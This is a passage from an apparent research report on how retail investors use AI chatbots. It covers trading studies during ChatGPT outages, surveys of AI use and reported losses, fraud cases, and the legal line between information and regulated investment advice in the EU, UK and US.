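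Xiaoxue He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, looked at private investors separately. During ChatGPT outages, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%, from about 65 to 61 per stock in each five-minute interval. Both results are narrowly significant at the usual level. They held up after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test showed no effect. A fault at a shared internet provider could also reduce trading by taking ChatGPT and some brokers' apps offline together. The half-hour delay in the Singapore study counts against that explanation, because a broken trading app would stop orders immediately.

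The outages show that people trade more when they have ChatGPT, but not whether they trade better. Making 6% more trades costs private investors money unless the extra trades are good ones. The slides also argue that ChatGPT leads private investors to herd, or trade in the same direction.

Researchers disagree about who benefits. The Singapore study concludes that AI adds to the advantage that institutions already have in handling information. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports a more encouraging finding for private investors, from a study co-written by Xiumin Martin of Washington University in St. Louis. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their trades around companies' quarterly earnings calls have come to look more like those of institutions. Both studies could be right if private investors have improved but professionals have improved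 more. However, trading more like an institution doesn't necessarily mean earning more, and a comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT also picks up other changes, such as the departure of people who had started trading during the pandemic.

In records from China, the chatbot's answers seem hard to separate from market sentiment. HEC Paris describes a study of more than 1.7 million stock-related questions that users put to one of the country's largest AI platforms. According to CUHK Business School, when users asked more about a share, it tended to trade more heavily and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices tended to widen. People who asked about a share when many others did were therefore likely to pay more to trade it. Fan Wu, one of the study's three researchers, thinks that AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment" and has no independent influence on trading.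 Wu adds that users who trust the answers may still push up the price by acting on them together.

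## Surveys, reported losses and legal responsibility

Trading records show what some users of AI do with their money, but not how many investors use it or how many lose money because of it. In recent surveys, the share of investors who use AI ranges from 14% to 80%, mainly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents.

### How many investors use chatbots

The broadest British figure comes from *AI Consumer Research* (2026), commissioned by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. In its April 2026 online survey of 5,026 adults with a bank account, 16% said they currently used an AI tool to help with, or do, at least one money task, such as budgeting, reviewing investments or completing a tax return.

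Gallup surveyed 5,075 US adults in March and April for the financial services firm Edward Jones. About one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, according to Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*. The headline makes the figure sound as if it covered all Americans, not just those who had sought advice.

Other surveys were specifically about investing. YouGov polled Americans who manage their own investments. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports a survey by the fund company Fidelity International, and Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) cites one by the polling firm Opinium. The financial website Investing.com published its own survey in *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment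 Decisions* (2026). InvestmentNews' *AI adoption in investing hits inflection point* (2026) covers a survey by BridgeWise, which sells AI investment analysis. The FCA surveyed younger people for *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*.

| Who ran or paid for it | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 854 US investors without a current adviser | Use AI to learn about investment products or strategies | 14% |
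| Fidelity International | UK part of a survey of 13,000 investors | Use generative AI to support investment decisions | 23% |
| Opinium | 836 UK investors | Have used AI to look up investment information | 54% |
| Investing.com | 938 US investors | Have used AI to assist with investment decisions | 62% |
| BridgeWise | 2,100 people in 19 countries | Already use AI to support investment-related decisions | 78% |
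| FCA | 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who own or are considering investments | Have used AI for help with investing | about 80% |

Someone who once asked ChatGPT what a bond is could truthfully tell Opinium that they had used AI to look up investment information. They might not tell YouGov that they use AI to learn about investing, especially if they were choosing from a long list of sources (AI came eleventh in YouGov's ranking). Answers also depend on which tools the question covers. In 2025 the trading platform eToro surveyed 11,000 investors in 13 countries, and nearly one in five used AI tools to make or adjust portfolio decisions (Euronews, 2025). The figure for choosing stocks with tools like ChatGPT or Gemini was 13%, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *Experts Urge Caution About Using ChatGPT To Pick Stocks*.

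Reported AI use also varies widely by age. In Fidelity's survey, 36% of British investors under 35 used AI for investment decisions, compared with 5% of those over 55. The FCA's 80% figure excludes everyone over 40.

Companies that sell investing services tend to publish high figures for AI use. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), from a US company that offers investment accounts, reports that 75% of investors use AI for decisions. But the sponsor's interest can't be the main explanation, since the highest figure comes from a regulator that was warning people about AI. Headlines can also misdescribe who was surveyed. The consultancy EY found that 49% of the consumers it surveyed had used AI for savings or investment decisions, but InvestmentNews' *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions* (2026) called these consumers investors.

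In the FCA's larger survey, about a third of the people who had recently shopped for investments used AI to help. Of those users, 78% compared its advice with other sources, but only 18% said they followed its suggestion. That is about 6% of everyone who had shopped for investments. The 6% figure is based on a small group, because only 630 people in the survey had used AI to choose any kind of financial product.

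Probably about half of British and American investors have tried a chatbot for investing, perhaps a fifth use one regularly, and fewer than that follow its suggestions.

### The claim that 19% lost money

The most quoted figure on harm comes from Pearl.com, which had the research firm Censuswide survey 2,000 American adults in 2025. Nineteen percent said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from AI. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) and Live Science both repeated the figure.

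According to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025), respondents to Pearl's survey decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and Pearl didn't ask how they had lost the money. The reported losses could therefore include tax penalties, falls in share prices and disappointing purchases.

The numbers are also difficult to reconcile. Only 20% of respondents said they had acted on financial advice from AI. If 19% of all respondents lost more than $100 that way, then 95% of those who acted on the advice did, which is very hard to believe. The questions may have covered different periods, or people may have understood them differently. In the same survey, 22% said they used AI for advice on buying stocks, more than the 20% who said they had acted on any financial advice from it.

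*Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI* (Kessel, 2025) applies the 19% to people who took AI advice in its headline, but to all Americans in the summary beneath it. If the headline is right, only 3.8% of adults lost money (19% of the 20% who took AI advice).

A more careful survey supports roughly the lower number. The Harris Poll questioned 2,003 US adults in June 2026 for the personal finance website NerdWallet. El Issa and Renter report in *Data* that 26% had asked a chatbot a personal finance question, 27% of those had acted on its advice, and 29% of those who acted said that the most recent time had hurt their finances.

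$$0.26 \times 0.27 \times 0.29 \approx 0.02$$

So about 2% of American adults reported harm, and by the same calculation about 2.7% reported a benefit. The share who have ever lost money is probably higher, because NerdWallet asked only about the latest occasion. Both figures depend on the answers of only about 130 people who had acted on advice, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

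Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. NerdWallet earns money when readers choose its partners' financial products, and chatbots compete for those readers. Pearl's interest is more direct, because it sells AI answers checked by a network of 12,000 human experts. Its chief executive concluded from the survey that AI is "not a stand-alone solution for professional services", according to FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren't Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025). Pearl had promoted the same service months earlier with another Censuswide survey, in *Americans Are Ready to Sue AI* (2025).

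Even an accurate count of people who lost $100 wouldn't show how many received bad advice. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to put $2,000 into a broad index fund, which returns 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 16%. The investor loses more than $100 if the return is below −5%, which is about 0.8 standard deviations under the average and happens in roughly 21% of years. With $20,000 in the same fund, the chance of losing that much rises to about 30%, although the advice is just as good.

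A fair measure of loss would compare the person's result with the result of what they would otherwise have done. Someone who moved from a single stock into an index fund may have lost $500 but avoided losing $5,000. People can also lose money through bad advice without noticing, for example by paying high fees on a fund that went up.

Bad financial information also comes from sources other than AI. 401(k) Specialist's *Online Financial Advice Could Come with Hidden Costs* reports a survey in which 39% of respondents said they had lost $250 or more through bad advice. The CFP Board, which certifies human financial planners, sponsored the survey. It has the same weaknesses as Pearl's, but it suggests that chatbots should be compared with the rest of the internet rather than with perfect advice.

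### Documented cases

Well-documented cases of someone losing money on an investment because of a chatbot's answer are very hard to find. Nearly all public cases involving both AI and investor losses are frauds.

*Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit by the SEC, the US securities regulator, against two shell companies. The SEC alleges that they impersonated advisers at real firms, drew more than 300 investors into WhatsApp groups, and took $12.5 million through a fake AI platform for trading cryptocurrencies. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) puts the losses from fake AI trading schemes at more than $15 million. The two reports may cover some of the same losses, so adding their figures could count money twice. The "AI" was only bait and the trading signals never existed, so these investors would have lost their money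 however good language models were at analysis.

In another case, Christopher Woolcott admitted forging documents and inventing identities, with guidance from a real chatbot, ChatGPT, to promote a bogus £154 million takeover of the oil company Touchstone Exploration. He hoped to double the value of his own shares, worth nearly £70,000, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). Anyone who bought shares because of the forgeries was deceived by Woolcott rather than misled by a model's error. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a report on AI in consumer finance, predicts that AI will speed up existing kinds of fraud more than it will create new ones.

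In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic who knew the subject looked up the sources and found that some didn't exist. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model in the work. The report was about the welfare system, so no investor lost money, but a firm could make the same mistake in a report on a company.

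Unsuitable advice is harder to document because the answer may contain no false statement. In an invented example from Live Science, Suzy follows a chatbot's retirement plan that overlooks her spouse's poor health and raises her health insurance premiums two years later. Suzy may never learn that another plan would have suited her better.

Some users must have lost money on concentrated bets in autumn 2026, when shares in Nvidia, a large holding in ChatGPT 5.0's test portfolios, fell by nearly half. But nobody has published the records of people who bought such portfolios, and some of them may have knowingly asked for a risky one.

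Few cases come to light because a loss from bad advice looks the same as a loss from bad luck, conversations with chatbots are private, and a person who loses $500 has little reason to hire a lawyer. When a licensed adviser sells unsuitable products, complaints to the firm or an ombudsman can reveal the pattern. British users of a general chatbot have no such way to complain, so there is no equivalent record of their losses.

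Successes probably reach the press more easily than losses. In March 2023 the comparison website Finder had ChatGPT select 38 stocks, and the portfolio had gained nearly 55% by the time Reuters covered it in 2025. Reuters pointed out that US shares had boomed. The S&P 500 rose from about 4,000 to over 6,000 in the same period, so an index fund would have done about as well. This portfolio and the shortage of documented losses are both weak evidence of how ordinary users have fared.

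### When a recommendation becomes regulated advice

The law treats an opinion about a share differently from advice to a particular person. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about a transaction in a financial instrument. A recommendation is personal if the adviser presents it as suitable for that client or bases it on the client's circumstances. For example, "You're 30 and can take some risk, so buy ten Nvidia shares" is a personal recommendation, while "Nvidia leads the market for AI chips" is information.

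UK law forbids giving investment advice as a business without authorisation. The rule covers only advice about a particular investment, so "buy a broad index fund" is usually general guidance, while "buy VTI" could be regulated advice. A sensible answer from a chatbot can therefore be more likely to count as regulated advice than a vague one.

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Publishers are exempt, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that tailors its answer to a user's savings doesn't fit the exemption very well. Its developer could argue that it sells a general writing and research tool and so isn't in the business of advising on securities,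 but it is uncertain how a court would rule.

Anyone who gives regulated advice must do much more than avoid false statements. An EU adviser must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, aims and ability to bear losses, then recommend only what is suitable. UK firms have similar obligations, and a Consumer Duty that requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. American investment advisers are fiduciaries, and brokers must act in a private client's best interest when making a recommendation.

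These duties apply to the advice as it was given, whatever happens to the price afterwards. An adviser who puts a cautious pensioner's savings into shares in five chip companies has given bad advice even if all five double in price. A fall in the value of a suitable fund does not by itself give the client a claim.

### What a licensed firm owes when it uses a model

A licensed firm can't pass these duties on to its software. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, said in a May 2024 statement that management remains responsible for a firm's decisions whether people or AI tools make them, according to FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services*. The duty to protect customers also remains, according to Jones (2024) in *EU watchdog says banks must take full responsibility when using AI*.

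Similarly, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, told its members in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. In the UK, the Consumer Duty and the rules that hold senior managers personally accountable will stay as they are, although A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) predicts that the FCA will clarify how they apply to AI that acts on its own.

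Blaming a chatbot for its mistakes may not protect a firm from liability. In a small 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere and didn't concern investments, but financial rules would also count against a bank that tried the same defence.

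A company that uses AI software can be a fiduciary, as Mezzi is, and its customers can then hold the company responsible. The financial planner Bobbi Rebell's remark to Morga that "There's no AI that is a fiduciary" is true only of the software.

Legal protection is weaker for conflicts of interest. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts created by their predictive technology, rather than just disclose them. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Since a disclosed conflict made no significant difference to investors in the Bayreuth experiment, the stricter approach probably had some merit. American firms still have their existing duties, but they may find it easier to defend a biased assistant that comes with a warning.

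### Where general chatbots fall

Euronews reported in October 2025 that, according to ESMA, no publicly available AI tool was authorised to give investment advice in the EU. ESMA had already warned investors, in *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* (2025), to be careful with public AI tools that recommend investments. In the US, the SEC, FINRA and state regulators issued a joint alert in January 2024 about fraudsters who exploit interest in AI.

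The FCA says that general chatbots are outside its rules because nobody set them up to give financial advice, but that a tool built for that purpose would probably fall within them. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes the conclusion that users of general chatbots aren't receiving regulated advice.

He has a point, because a user who gives a chatbot their age, savings and aims and gets back a list of shares has received something that looks just like a personal recommendation. But if every such answer needed a licence, developers might have their models refuse all questions about investments, and people would lose the advice on index funds and diversification that seems to have helped Mezzi's customers. A rule limited to recommendations of specific securities would block less of that advice, though it would have to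 address answers such as "buy VTI", which recommend a specific index fund.

Many users wrongly assume that they have protection. The FCA asked people what they could do if something went wrong after a general chatbot advised them on investments. Only 40% knew that they had no formal route to put things right, and another 39% said they weren't sure what they could do. Among people who used AI for personal finance, 41% chose at least one protection that doesn't exist. This mistake was more common among regular users who trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them (39%) than among those who didn't (18%).

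The rules may change. The Mills Review's first recommendation is that the FCA study how general models outside its rules influence financial decisions, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *The Mills Review*. The FCA gave itself three to six months to decide whether its rules need to cover such models, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026). The review came out in July 2026, so a decision is due by about January 2027. In October Jessica Rusu, an FCA board member, said the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was blurring, Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reported. The regulator was also urging AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' guidance clearer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

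Users could also sue a developer directly for giving unlicensed advice, and medical cases may test that argument first. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a similar claim under California law. If either succeeds, an investor might make the same argument about financial advice, but would still have to show that the advice caused the loss. That is difficult when a sensible portfolio could have fallen in the same month.
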